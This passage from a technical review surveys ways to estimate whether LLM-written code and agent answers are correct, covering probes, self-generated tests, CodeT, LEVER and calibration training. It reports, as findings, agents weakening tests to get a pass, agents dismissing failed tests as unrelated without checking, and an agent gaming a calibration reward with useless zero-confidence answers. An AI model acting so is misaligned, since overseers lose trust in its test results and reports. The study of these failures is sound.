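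However, MMLU and TriviaQA both test factual knowledge. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tried their trivia probe on material less similar to trivia. It worked on questions about cities, birth years and Olympic medals, and even on simple sums. But on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, its accuracy was close to chance, and adding more trivia labels made no difference.

The failure seems to come from the transfer between domains, not from the maths questions themselves. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes that also read only the question, but were trained on maths labels, could predict success on GSM8K, with a best test score of 0.767. The maths labels thus gave the probes useful information that 48,540 labels from another domain did not.

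Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had more success in transferring probes from facts to maths in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. They asked models for long factual texts and used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to check every name, date and citation. They then trained probes on the resulting labels to flag invented details as the model writes. Without any training on maths, the probes separated right from wrong solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. Semantic entropy reached 0.85 for the smaller of the two models and 0.79 for the larger.

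These probes learned from rather noisy labels. To measure the noise, the researchers planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The web check caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged details, so *f* was about 0.19 and *t* about 0.84. The probes' good ranking on maths agrees with the theory that ranking can survive such errors. The formula also predicts that the raw probabilities would be badly off, with a confidence of 0.84 for a detail that is certainly correct and 0.19 for an invented one, even before the probe moves to a new domain.

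The two studies' results probably differ partly because Obeso and colleagues' probes used the whole solution, whereas the trivia probe used only the question. While writing a wrong step, a model may show signs of uncertainty that were absent before it began the solution. The studies also used different maths problems, so this explanation remains a guess.

There is less evidence for transfer to code. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, including two of short Python tasks, but trained and tested the supervised detectors within each dataset. Even with training data from the same dataset, a probe called SAPLMA did worse on code than on question answering. Its average AUROC was 0.71 on code and 0.81 on question answering for Llama-3.1-8B, and 0.60 and 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

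The probe's lower AUROC on code may be due to labelling errors. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to label every output, including programs that they could have run. If this judge makes more mistakes on code than on trivia, its mistakes reduce the measured AUROC more on code. With *a* + *b* = 0.5, for example, a true AUROC of 0.80 on code would appear as 0.65. Running the programs against hidden tests would show whether labelling errors explain the result.

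### The tasks that come with tests

Exact labels for code have another weakness, which more careful testing can't fix. They exist only for tasks that somebody can test, and those tasks are not a random sample of what people ask models to do. Testable tasks tend to have a clear specification, a definite result and a project with tests already in place. There are also few of them. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* had 6,000 training problems from MATH but only 458 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

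Suppose that 30% of requests come with tests, and that among outputs with a certain set of features, 85% are correct if the task has tests and 60% if it doesn't. An estimator trained on execution labels gives all of these outputs a confidence of 85%, but the share that is correct over all requests is 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 67.5%. The estimator would still look perfectly calibrated on a test set of executable tasks.

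Reweighting the training data can help if the difference lies in the features. For instance, if short functions are overrepresented among the testable tasks and length is a feature, the builder can give longer programs more weight. Reweighting does not help in the example, where outputs with identical features have different chances of being correct. Estimating that difference requires labels from the untested tasks.

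Shahidi and colleagues suggest that a judge tuned on changes that have tests could also score similar changes that have none. This is plausible, but their experiments don't check this, because they tuned a separate judge for the performance agent and measured it against merge decisions.

Proxy labels are available for all requests, which is a strong reason to use them even when execution labels exist. On the testable tasks, a builder can estimate *t* and *f* by comparing the two kinds of label, without collecting more. But those rates may not hold for the other tasks. A judge that reliably recognizes a correct sorting function may be much worse at telling whether a refactoring has left a program's behaviour unchanged.

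The experts' time is therefore best spent labeling a random sample of the requests that have no tests. In the example, 100 such labels would estimate the 60% with a standard error of 5 points, enough to detect a 25-point gap. But the experts need more than a quick look at each request. Meta's engineers had five minutes per patch, and only 7 of their 72 ratings of failed patches were "incorrect".

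## Using test outcomes as features

Most requests come without trusted tests, but a system can often still run the generated program. It can record whether the program crashes, whether it passes model-written tests, and whether it behaves like other programs written for the same task. None of these features proves a program correct, and passing model-written tests is the easiest to overrate.

### Errors and results

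An error is stronger evidence than a clean run. If the environment is sound, a program that does not compile or that crashes on a valid input is almost certainly wrong. A program that runs without errors can still easily be wrong, as the statistical analyses mentioned earlier showed.

Execution errors are also useful only where wrong programs tend to raise them. In *LEVER*, Ni, Iyer and colleagues (2023) sampled many programs per question from InCoder, an early code model, and chose the most probable one. Discarding programs that raised an error before choosing increased accuracy from 33.7% to 41.2% on database queries, but only from 3.8% to 4.4% on maths problems, presumably because most of the wrong maths programs ran without errors.

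LEVER goes further and uses the result of running the program. It trains a verifier, a small model that reads the task, the program and the result, and returns a probability that the program is correct. Each training label comes from comparing the result with a known correct answer, which the verifier never sees. The paper illustrates the method with a question to a database about how many students in the class are between 20 and 30 years old.

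| Program | Result | Probability of writing it | Verifier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the names | John, … | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Count the names | 5 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Count the rows | 5 | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| Query a missing column | error | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The most probable program returns a list of names, but a "how many" question needs a number. LEVER adds up the products of all programs with the same result and picks the result with the highest total, which here is 5, with 0.23 + 0.12 = 0.35.

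LEVER raised the accuracy of Codex, an early OpenAI model, from 53.0% to 65.8% on questions about tables. When Ni and colleagues removed the execution results from the verifier's input, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on the table questions, 5.6 on MBPP, 3.0 on database queries and 1.2 on maths.

The 0.35 is a score for choosing between programs, not a 35% chance that a program is correct. The verifier's own output is closer to a confidence, but on three of the four datasets it distinguished poorly among the highest-scoring programs. The paper calls this poor calibration, but its plots measure ranking, by showing how accuracy changes as low-scoring programs are removed.

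### From a test result to a probability

Suppose an estimator gives a program 60% confidence before any tests. Labelled records show that correct programs pass all their self-generated tests 70% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time, so *t* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.2. If the program passes, its chance of being correct becomes

0.6 × 0.7 / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.84.

If it fails, the chance becomes

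0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.36.

The failure is far from conclusive because self-generated tests often require wrong answers, and 30% of the correct programs fail for that reason.

If the first estimate already reflects how hard the task is, and tests for hard tasks are less reliable, then rates measured over all tasks will give the wrong update.

### Ten tests by one author

Passed tests count as separate pieces of evidence only if their results are independent. Suppose 90% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones pass any single test. If the results of ten tests were independent, a correct program would pass them all with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and a wrong one with probability 0.5¹⁰ = 0.001. Ten passes would then raise the probability that a program is correct from 60% to 99.8%.

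But one model wrote all ten tests from one reading of the task, so their errors are correlated. Suppose that for 20% of wrong programs, the tests share the program's mistake and all of them pass. For the other 80%, each test passes 37.5% of the time. For 30% of correct programs, the model misunderstood something when writing the tests, and each test has a one-in-three chance of requiring a wrong answer. For the other 70%, every test is right. A single test still passes for 90% of correct programs and 50% of wrong ones, but further tests add much less information than they would if their errors were independent.

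| Tests passed | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence if errors come together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 2 of 2 | 83% | 80% |
| 5 of 5 | 97% | 84% |
| 10 of 10 | 99.8% | 84% |

If the tests' errors are correlated, ten tests have a *t* of about 0.7 and an *f* of about 0.2, the rates used in the update above. Running a thousand tests would still leave the confidence at 84%, because more tests from the same author would not expose the 20% of wrong programs that share the author's mistake.

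An estimator trained on labelled records, like the one in the first section, avoids this problem because the frequencies it learns already reflect the shared mistakes.

### Agreement between programs

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeT*, combined self-generated tests with agreement between programs. One model writes many programs and many tests for a task, and the system runs every program on every test. Programs that pass exactly the same tests form a group *S*, with the score

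*f*(*S*) = (number of programs in the group) × (number of tests they pass).

Here *f* is a score, not the false-pass rate. In the paper's example, the task is to square a number. Two programs pass the same three tests and score 2 × 3 = 6. A third program passes four tests, but no other program passes the same four, so it scores 1 × 4 = 4. The system picks one of the first two programs.

Scoring a group of programs by its size times the number of tests it passes can correct for bad tests. One HumanEval task is to check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. A group of 61 correct programs passed 218 tests, for a score of 13,298. Another 30 programs mishandled numbers equal to the threshold but passed 226 tests, for a score of 6,780. Ranking the groups by the share of tests passed would have put the incorrect programs first.

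Choosing programs this way raised the success rate of a Codex model on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8%. The first ten tests raised it by 9.5 points, to 56.5%, and using up to 500 added only another 9.3 points.

The method assumes that the model draws programs and tests independently and that two wrong programs rarely behave alike. Its score only ranks the groups relative to each other, so even the top group may be wrong. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, picking from the top group raised the success rate from 0.7% to 2.1%, so about 98% of the picks were still wrong. An estimator can instead use the fraction of programs in the group and the fraction of tests they pass as two features, and learn from labels how well they predict correctness. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) instead uses the agreement to discard invalid tests.

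Programs' outputs can also be compared with each other, which requires no expected answers. Suppose five attempts at the pattern task from the first section all receive the words red, green and the letters a, b, b. If three return True and two return False, at least two are wrong, whichever answer is right. The entropy of this split is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67, compared with 0 when all five agree. For comparison with their own method, Chen and colleagues grouped programs by their outputs and chose from the largest group. This reached 55.1% on HumanEval, well below the 65.8% with expected answers.

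Several newer methods refine the idea:

- *Code-MUE* (2026) estimates uncertainty from how sampled programs behave when run, without trusted tests or access to the model's internals.
- He, Sharma and David (2026), in *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation*, measure how much the programs' behaviour differs as well as whether it does.
- *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) pools programs from different models and reports a stronger correlation with correctness. It leaves out tasks with more than one correct behaviour, where two correct programs can disagree.

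Two programs can agree on a few inputs by luck. If one counts passengers older than 60 and the other counts those aged 60 or more, they differ only when somebody is exactly 60. Symbolic execution looks for such cases systematically. It replaces the inputs with symbols, records the conditions under which each program takes each path, and searches for an input on which the two programs differ.

Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, grouped five programs per problem by equivalence. No procedure can decide equivalence for all programs, so they searched each pair for a difference for up to ten seconds and counted the pair as equivalent if they found none. Programs that are hard to analyse therefore tend to be counted as equivalent, which makes the estimator overconfident about them. Recording timeouts as a separate feature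 would avoid this.

On easy problems, the uncertainty score's correlation with the share of tests passed was between −0.51 and −0.56 for GPT-3.5, and between −0.24 and −0.31 for a weaker model. The published formula needs care before reuse because it adds up −log *p* over the groups without weighting each term by *p*. As a result, a four-to-one split gets a higher uncertainty score than a three-to-two split, which is the reverse of their order under ordinary entropy.

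The paper also reports that its rule for withholding answers wrongly accepted 0.01% of outputs. That figure cannot be right, because one error among the benchmark's 831 problems would be 0.12%. The other published figures, 81.2% correct decisions and 17.5% wrong rejections, leave about 1.3% for wrong acceptances.

### Three signals compared

*Code Is More Than Text* tested symbolic grouping on five newer open models, where it averaged an AUROC of only about 0.60. The study's main purpose was to compare and combine three other signals, each of which is higher for more uncertain outputs.

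The **token entropy** score is the average of the five highest entropy values in the program. At each position, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, summed over all possible next tokens. The score uses only the most uncertain positions because one wrong operator can break a program.

**Plan disagreement** measures how much the model's plans for a task differ, without using the code. The model writes ten plans in plain language, each with six to ten steps, and a variant of ROUGE-L compares them step by step. The score is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs of plans, so every program for the same task gets the same score.

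**Test failure** is 1 minus the share of ten self-generated tests that the program passes. Crashes and timeouts count as failed tests.

The three scores have different scales, so the study replaces each score by its rank in the evaluation set, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The combined score is

0.2 × (entropy rank) + 0.4 × (plan rank) + 0.4 × (test rank).

The benchmarks were HumanEval, MBPP and two parts of APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites. The table gives AUROC averaged over the four. The second column gives each model's best result among the methods borrowed from natural-language work.

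| Model | Best borrowed method | Token entropy | Plans | Tests | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.728 | 0.728 | 0.662 | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.700 | 0.599 | 0.636 | 0.745 | 0.747 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.692 | 0.688 | 0.651 | 0.738 | 0.773 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.689 | 0.588 | 0.706 | 0.751 | 0.770 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.669 | 0.673 | 0.716 | 0.764 | 0.791 |
| Average | 0.696 | 0.655 | 0.674 | 0.752 | 0.776 |

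The main result is the rise from 0.696 to 0.776. Self-generated tests account for most of it, reaching 0.752 on their own. On average, neither of the other two signals beats the best borrowed method.

Removing one signal at a time also shows that the tests contribute the most. On MBPP with Qwen3-Coder-30B, the combination of all three signals had an AUROC of 0.748. Removing the tests lowered it by 13.1 points, to 0.617, while removing the plans lowered it by 0.9 points and removing token entropy by 0.2. The three signals are only weakly correlated with one another (0.10 to 0.18), but a signal that differs from the tests improves the ranking only if it also predicts correctness.

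The paper's text overstates how well the combination does in its tables. For Qwen3-14B, the text reports a 7.2-point lead over the best single signal, but the tests alone reach 0.763, so the lead is 3.7 points. The text also describes the combination as best or tied for best with every model on every benchmark. In the tables, it has the highest AUROC in ten of the twenty cases, ties for the highest in one and falls short in nine. For example, on the easier APPS problems with Qwen3-14B, token entropy alone scores 0.813 and the combination scores 0.792.

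The combined score is based on ranks, which only compare an output with the rest of its set, so it is not a probability. Qwen3-14B solved 87.5% of the HumanEval problems and 28.2% of the harder APPS problems, yet ranking spreads both sets over the same range from 0 to 1. The same score can therefore correspond to very different chances of being correct. The study reports no ECE or Brier score. A new output has no rank until the builder compares it with a stored set.

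### When the program and the tests misread the task alike

Every method so far fails if the model consistently misunderstands the task. One HumanEval problem asks for a list in ascending or descending order, depending on "sum( first index value, last index value)". This means adding the first and last values, but the top-ranked CodeT group added all the values from first to last. In 53 of the 164 problems, the early Codex model tested had written a correct program that did not make the top group. Chen and colleagues attribute about 80% of these cases to the model failing to understand the description.

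*EXECCRITIC* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that overlooks empty lists both when repairing a function and when writing the test, so the test passes and the bug remains.

ExecCritic divides the work between a test agent and a repair agent. The test agent sees the issue and the old code but never the repair. Its test must fail on the old code, which rules out tests that accept anything. The system then freezes the test, and the repair agent revises its patch until the test passes or it runs out of attempts, so it can still submit a patch that fails. *TDD-Agent* (2026) instead lets one agent revise both code and tests. That agent can fix a bad test, but it can also produce a pass by weakening a good one, so an estimator's inputs should include whether the agent edited a test after a failure.

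Separation alone was not enough. The table shows how often Qwen-3.5-35B, an openly available model, repaired the software in SWE-bench Verified using tests from different sources. A valid test here is one that fails on the old code and passes with the developers' patch.

| Source of the test | Tasks with a valid test | Tasks repaired |
|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2% |
| The same Qwen model | 22.2% | 57.3% |
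| Qwen, trained to write tests | 62.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 87.8% | 65.3% |
| Official hidden tests | – | 69.4% |

Tests from the untrained Qwen model did more harm than good, even though it wrote them without seeing the repair. Tao and colleagues point out that separate agents can still share a mistaken reading, so their errors are not statistically independent. The experiment measured repairs rather than confidence, but the result also applies to features, where who wrote the test matters as much as whether the program passed. The same effect appears in older models. CodeGen's success rate on HumanEval under CodeT rose from 36.7% to 47.7% when a stronger Codex model wrote the tests instead of CodeGen itself.

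The most discouraging results come from long tasks. In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten coding agents build software features in stages, with each stage building on the agent's own earlier code. The benchmark has 73 features divided into 263 stages. The agents could write and run their own tests, but received no information about the hidden tests for each stage.

The last tests the agent ran passed in 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of these stages passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 45.2% of stages where the agent's last tests failed and 50.4% of all stages.

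These shares give *t* and *f*. Of the 2,630 stages with ten agents, 1,326 passed the hidden tests and 1,304 failed. The agents' own tests had passed in about 1,023 of the stages that passed and about 918 of those that failed, so *t* = 0.77 and *f* = 0.70. At these rates, passed self-tests would raise a confidence of 60% to only 62%, not 84%. Used alone as a feature, self-test results have an AUROC of about 0.53.

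Two things probably explain the contrast with short functions. Agents revise their code until their own tests pass, so most wrong code also ends up passing them. Errors from earlier stages also persist, and the agents' tests seldom cover them. When the previous stage had failed its hidden tests, stages that passed their self-tests went on to pass the hidden tests only 24.5% of the time. When the previous stage had passed, the rate was 71.3%, compared with 70.2% for all stages that followed a pass, so even then the self-tests added almost no information.

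In 239 stages, the agent started from code without a known failure and its tests addressed every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. These failures do not seem to come from unfair hidden tests. Wrong logic or a misread specification explained 54.4% of them, and missed cases or partial work explained another 24.3%. The first author also traced the source of the first failed expectation in 60 such stages. The specification stated the expectation in 34 stages and implied it in 12, and the expectation followed from the existing code in the other 14.

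Whether the self-tests covered every requirement predicted hidden-test results better than whether they passed. Stages whose self-tests addressed every requirement passed the hidden tests 54.9% of the time, compared with 42.1% for stages whose self-tests addressed only some. That gap is about 13 points, while the gap between stages that passed and failed their self-tests was 7.5 points. Language models judged the coverage, and an estimator could also use them to do this.

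Failed self-tests also need checking. The agents dismissed 321 of 367 final failures as unrelated to their changes or already present before them, but had run the same test on the starting code in only 23 of those cases. A system can run the failed tests on the starting code itself. A test that passed before the change and fails after it is much stronger evidence against the program than one that failed both times.

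### What execution costs

For short functions, writing the tests takes far longer than running them. In *Code Is More Than Text*, Qwen3-14B took 269 seconds in total to write ten tests for each of the 164 HumanEval problems, and running them took about 2 seconds. Including the program itself, the tests took 3.06 seconds per problem, compared with 2.29 for token entropy and 6.55 for the plans. The plans took the longest and added under a point on MBPP, so they are the first thing to drop when time is short.

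Other methods need many program runs or comparisons. With 100 programs and up to 500 tests, CodeT can need 50,000 runs per problem. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) used CodeT for comparison but cut the limit from 500 tests to 100 on longer problems because writing the tests took so much computation. The time needed for symbolic comparison grows with the number of pairs of programs. At up to ten seconds per pair, five programs (10 pairs) take at most 100 seconds, but 20 programs (190 pairs) can take over half an hour. He et al. report that their measure needs 48–79% less time than existing methods based on several samples.

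Running tests is only worthwhile if the result could change the decision. For example, a system might accept programs with at least 80% confidence and use tests with the *t* of 0.7 and *f* of 0.2 from above. A program that starts at 95% only drops to 88% after a failure, so the system accepts it either way. One that starts at 30% only rises to 60% after a pass, so the system rejects it either way. The result can change the decision only for programs that start between about 53% and 91%.

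Signals that take little compute could supply that starting value. *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues, 2026) recommends using them this way but does not test such a gate. It does test relying on these signals alone, using three small models on two benchmarks. Rewriting a program whenever a probe of the model's internal state indicated uncertainty lowered the success rate in five of six configurations, while rewriting until the tests passed raised it by 6 to 26 points. Those tests were apparently the benchmark's own, so self-generated tests would help less.

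### When the code cannot be run

Some programs need a database, special hardware or inputs that the system lacks, and others are unsafe to run. The builder can still check whether the code parses, compiles and passes a type checker, and can compare its names with those in the specification. In FeatureArc, 236 of the 1,304 stage failures occurred because the hidden tests would not compile with the agent's code. About 140 of these came from a mismatch such as a missing function or a wrong parameter type. Wang and colleagues found that roughly three quarters of the missing names were in the specifications the agent had received, so a simple script could have looked for them.

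Token entropy and plan disagreement also remain available, with average AUROCs of 0.655 and 0.674 in the table above. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, token entropy had an AUROC between 0.625 and 0.690 on C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, where the researchers did not set up an environment to run tests. A learned verifier can also score code without running it.

The estimator's input must distinguish a program that nobody ran from one that failed. If the builder records both as "0% of tests passed", the estimator will score every unrun program as a failure. A separate "not run" value prevents this if the training data include labeled examples of unrun programs. In the earlier example, the confidence estimate for a program that nobody could run should stay at 60%, not fall to 36%.

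## Using tool results and agent records as features

An agent calls tools in a loop, and by the time it answers, it has left a record of every call and reply. It can run tests, query a database, search the web or read a document, and the replies can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that examining the model's internals cannot measure this source of error. An estimator that uses the record has a better chance of measuring it.

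### What a tool call adds

Suppose an agent has to answer the earlier question of how many episodes season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy* had. Its first search times out. The second returns two pages, one giving 24 and the other 23, and the agent answers 24 without looking further.

| Part of the record | Possible feature | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | Does it contain the answer? | Yes |
| Errors | Share of calls that failed | 1 of 2 |
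| Retries | Number of repeated calls | 1 |
| Contradictions | Number of different answers in the sources | 2 |
| Last check | Passed, failed or none | None |

Records of coding agents are longer and need a more detailed labelling scheme. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analyses 9,374 runs by 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It labels each step with one of 13 symbols that combine the agent's action with its result. An edit can be clean, cause a syntax error, cause an import error or change a file that the agent has already edited. A test run can pass, fail or crash.

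Step count alone can make a successful agent run look like a failed one. Two agents took 37 and 36 steps on the same one-line repair to Django. The one built on Claude 4 Sonnet reproduced the bug, made a single edit, checked it several times and succeeded. The one built on GPT-4 caused 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

When agents attempted the same task, the successful ones tended to read more of the code before editing and to spend more of their steps on checking. Each agent's habits hardly changed from task to task, so they may partly reflect how good the agent is. An estimator built for a single agent could therefore gain less from them.

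If an agent edits its code after its last passing test, the pass applies to an older version, so the builder should also record how many edits followed the last check.

### Tools that check and tools that supply evidence

*The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into two kinds. Verification tools, such as code interpreters, calculators, symbolic solvers and SQL databases, execute what the agent wrote and return a definite result. Evidence tools, such as web search and document retrieval, return text that may be irrelevant, outdated or false.

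A successful call to either kind of tool does not make the answer correct. The earlier database query ran without an error even though it listed the students' names instead of counting them. A successful search is even weaker evidence, because a search engine returns something for almost any query.

Some tools can both reveal errors and introduce them. A database returns an error when a query names a missing column, but it also supplies bad evidence if its tables are out of date.

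### Confidence on wrong answers

Xuan and colleagues tested whether the kind of tool affects how confident an agent is when it is wrong. They tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in three settings: answering from memory, answering with a prompt that let it call a tool, and answering after reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) on using the tool.

The model could use search to answer questions from NQ, a set of questions people typed into Google, and HotpotQA, which requires facts from several documents. It could use a code interpreter on three sets of competition maths problems. It stated a confidence with each answer. The table shows its average confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings, with its accuracy on all questions in parentheses.

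| Tool | Questions | From memory | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | NQ | 0.879 (15.5%) | 0.901 (34.3%) | 0.948 (43.1%) |
| Search | HotpotQA | 0.859 (18.7%) | 0.911 (22.4%) | 0.967 (27.4%) |
| Interpreter | AIME 2024 | 0.968 (12.2%) | 0.915 (4.4%) | 0.868 (18.2%) |
| Interpreter | AIME 2025 | 0.968 (15.7%) | 0.904 (5.8%) | 0.879 (19.8%) |
| Interpreter | MATH-500 | 0.971 (63.4%) | 0.913 (48.6%) | 0.890 (77.0%) |

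On every set, the agent's confidence in wrong answers rose when it used search and fell when it used the interpreter. The researchers attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Broken code produces an error message, but a search engine rarely indicates that its results fail to answer the question, and the agent may become more confident just because it has searched. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. One way to do so would be to hide the error messages.

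The comparison also mixes the effects of the tool and the questions, because search was used only for factual questions and the interpreter only for maths. Giving the model both tools on the same questions would separate these effects. The model tested had 3 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. The improvement with the interpreter is also of little use to someone relying on the agent's stated confidence, because the trained agent still stated about 87% confidence on the AIME 2024 problems it got wrong.

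A model's stated confidence can still be used as a feature. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that agents' stated confidence was too high but useful for ranking. The same 95% can mean different things after a search and after a calculation, so a builder should rescale stated confidence separately for each kind of tool.

### Rewarding an agent for honest confidence

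Xuan and colleagues also trained agents to state better numbers in the first place. If an agent states confidence *q*, their reward is

1 + β₁(1 − (1 − *q*)²) for a correct answer and −β₂*q*² for a wrong one,

where β₁ and β₂ control how much the stated confidence matters. With both set to 1, a correct answer at 90% earns 1.99 and a wrong answer at 90% loses 0.81. A correct answer earns at least 1 even at 0% confidence, and a wrong answer never earns more than 0, so being right always pays.

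An answer with chance *p* of being correct has the highest expected reward at

*q* = β₁*p* / (β₁*p* + β₂(1 − *p*)),

which equals *p* only if the two weights are equal. With unequal weights, the reward itself teaches the agent to overstate or understate its confidence.

An earlier reward did not guarantee a gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. It gave 1 − (1 − *q*)² for a correct answer and −*q*² for a wrong one, where *q* is the stated confidence, so both received 0 at 0% confidence. An agent can exploit this by giving useless wrong answers at 0% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated. Training the 3-billion-parameter search agent with this reward cut its ECE on NQ from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. With the new reward, its ECE was 0.303 and its accuracy was 45.5%.

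The new reward produced its largest cut in ECE, 68% (from 0.610 to 0.192), with the same small agent on SimpleQA-verified, a set of 1,000 factual questions that were not in its training data. Accuracy rose from 34.8% to 36.6%.

For comparison, rescaling the old agent's confidence lowered ECE only to 0.583. But the researchers used a fixed amount of rescaling, and fitting it to labelled answers would probably have worked much better. The rise in AUROC from 0.702 to 0.763 is better evidence that the training worked, since ordinary rescaling doesn't change how answers rank by confidence.

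### When search helps

Other results are more favourable to search. In *TimeSeek*, Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026) had ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, forecast the outcomes of 150 yes-or-no markets on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. Each model made forecasts at five points in a market's life, with and without web search. The search returned only pages from before the forecast date.

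The Brier skill score uses the market price as the baseline, so a positive score means the forecasts beat the market. Search raised the overall score of all ten models by between 0.14 and 0.59, though none beat the market overall. In 6 of the 50 combinations of model and time point, search made the forecasts worse.

The effect of search depended heavily on the subject. All ten models improved on economic questions, but seven got worse on politics. GPT-5.2 nearly matched the market on politics without search, scoring −0.005, but fell to −0.484 with search. Each category has only 30 markets, so the figures for single models could easily shift with another sample, and Lee and colleagues report no confidence intervals.

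Quality did not rise or fall steadily with the number of searches. Claude Opus 4.5 scored −0.811 when it searched one to three times, +0.109 when it searched four to seven times and −0.115 when it searched 13 times or more. Extra searches may not have caused the lower score in the last group, since the model may search more on harder questions. A logistic regression with a single weight for the number of searches would miss this pattern, but dividing the count into ranges avoids the problem.

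Lee and colleagues contrast the overconfidence that Xuan's team found with the results of Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*. That study asked models to guess the confidence label, from "low" to "very high", that scientists had attached to each of 300 statements in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Search raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 48.7% to 89.3%.

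This test gives weak evidence about calibration because it measures whether a model can reproduce the experts' confidence, not whether the model's own confidence matches how often it is right. The reports are also public and contain the labels, so a search may find the original sentence.

The forecasting results are harder to dismiss, but they need not contradict *The Confidence Dichotomy*. The Brier score covers all forecasts, whereas Xuan and colleagues compared confidence only on wrong answers. On NQ, training with search nearly tripled accuracy, while confidence on wrong answers rose by only 7 points. Without search, the model's confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 72 points (88% against 16%), assuming it was about as confident when right as when wrong. With search, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.528.

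Search therefore probably reduced the overall calibration error on NQ, even though it made the remaining wrong answers harder to spot. On HotpotQA, where accuracy rose less, the same estimate gives a gap of 67 points without search, compared with an ECE of 0.699 with search.

Better search can lower an agent's ECE without making the agent any better at recognizing its mistakes. The agents in these tests searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. When the small agent used live web search instead, its accuracy on SimpleQA-verified rose from 34.8% to 76.2%. At that accuracy, even an agent that always states 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.24, compared with the 0.610 measured with the Wikipedia copy.

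### Summarizing the whole run

An estimator can also use how certain the agent was at each step. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, introduce Holistic Trajectory Calibration (HTC), which turns the token probabilities of a complete run into 48 features:

- 19 describe how confidence changes during the run, such as the largest drop between two steps.
- 14 describe the first and last steps.
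- 10 describe how uneven the probabilities are within steps, and how much this varies.
- 5 describe length, such as the number of steps and the average number of tokens per step.

A logistic regression combines the features into a probability. A reduced version drops features that contribute little and keeps an average of 5 to 23, depending on the benchmark.

HTC does not use the tool replies as input. A failed search affects its estimate only if the agent then writes less confidently or takes more steps. To use errors and contradictions, a builder has to add them as separate features.

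Gemini 2.5 Pro labeled each final answer by comparing it with a reference, and it agreed with human experts on 90–95% of a sample. The table compares the reduced version with the agent's stated confidence and with the average token probability of its last step. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

| Benchmark | Stated confidence | Last step | HTC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.121, 0.655 | 0.101, 0.699 | 0.068, 0.752 |
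| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.454, 0.593 | 0.424, 0.614 | 0.102, 0.706 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.656, 0.614 | 0.686, 0.604 | 0.031, 0.644 |

In one SimpleQA run, the agent had to find how many corners Barcelona took in a 2006 football match. It answered zero, but the correct number was three. The last step's token probabilities gave this answer a confidence of 0.747, and HTC gave it 0.121.

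HTC improves calibration much more than ranking. The agent failed most questions on Humanity's Last Exam, so an estimator will have a low ECE on that benchmark if it gives nearly every answer a low confidence. HTC's Brier score was 0.090, the same score a constant confidence of 10% would get if one answer in ten were correct. With an AUROC of 0.644, HTC was only modestly able to distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

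HTC's ranking of answers carries over to new tasks better than its probabilities do. An HTC estimator trained on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, ranked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam as well as one trained on that exam (0.645 against 0.644). But its expected calibration error (ECE) was much higher, at 0.504 compared with 0.031 for the estimator trained on the exam.

Zhang and colleagues trained one confidence estimator on seven benchmarks and another on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing and other tools, then tested both on GAIA. They emphasize that the estimator trained on the seven benchmarks was better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.118 against 0.142. But the estimator trained on GAIA did better on the other two measures, with a Brier score of 0.233 against 0.245 and an AUROC of 0.686 against 0.647.

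### Difficulty, length and the quality of an attempt

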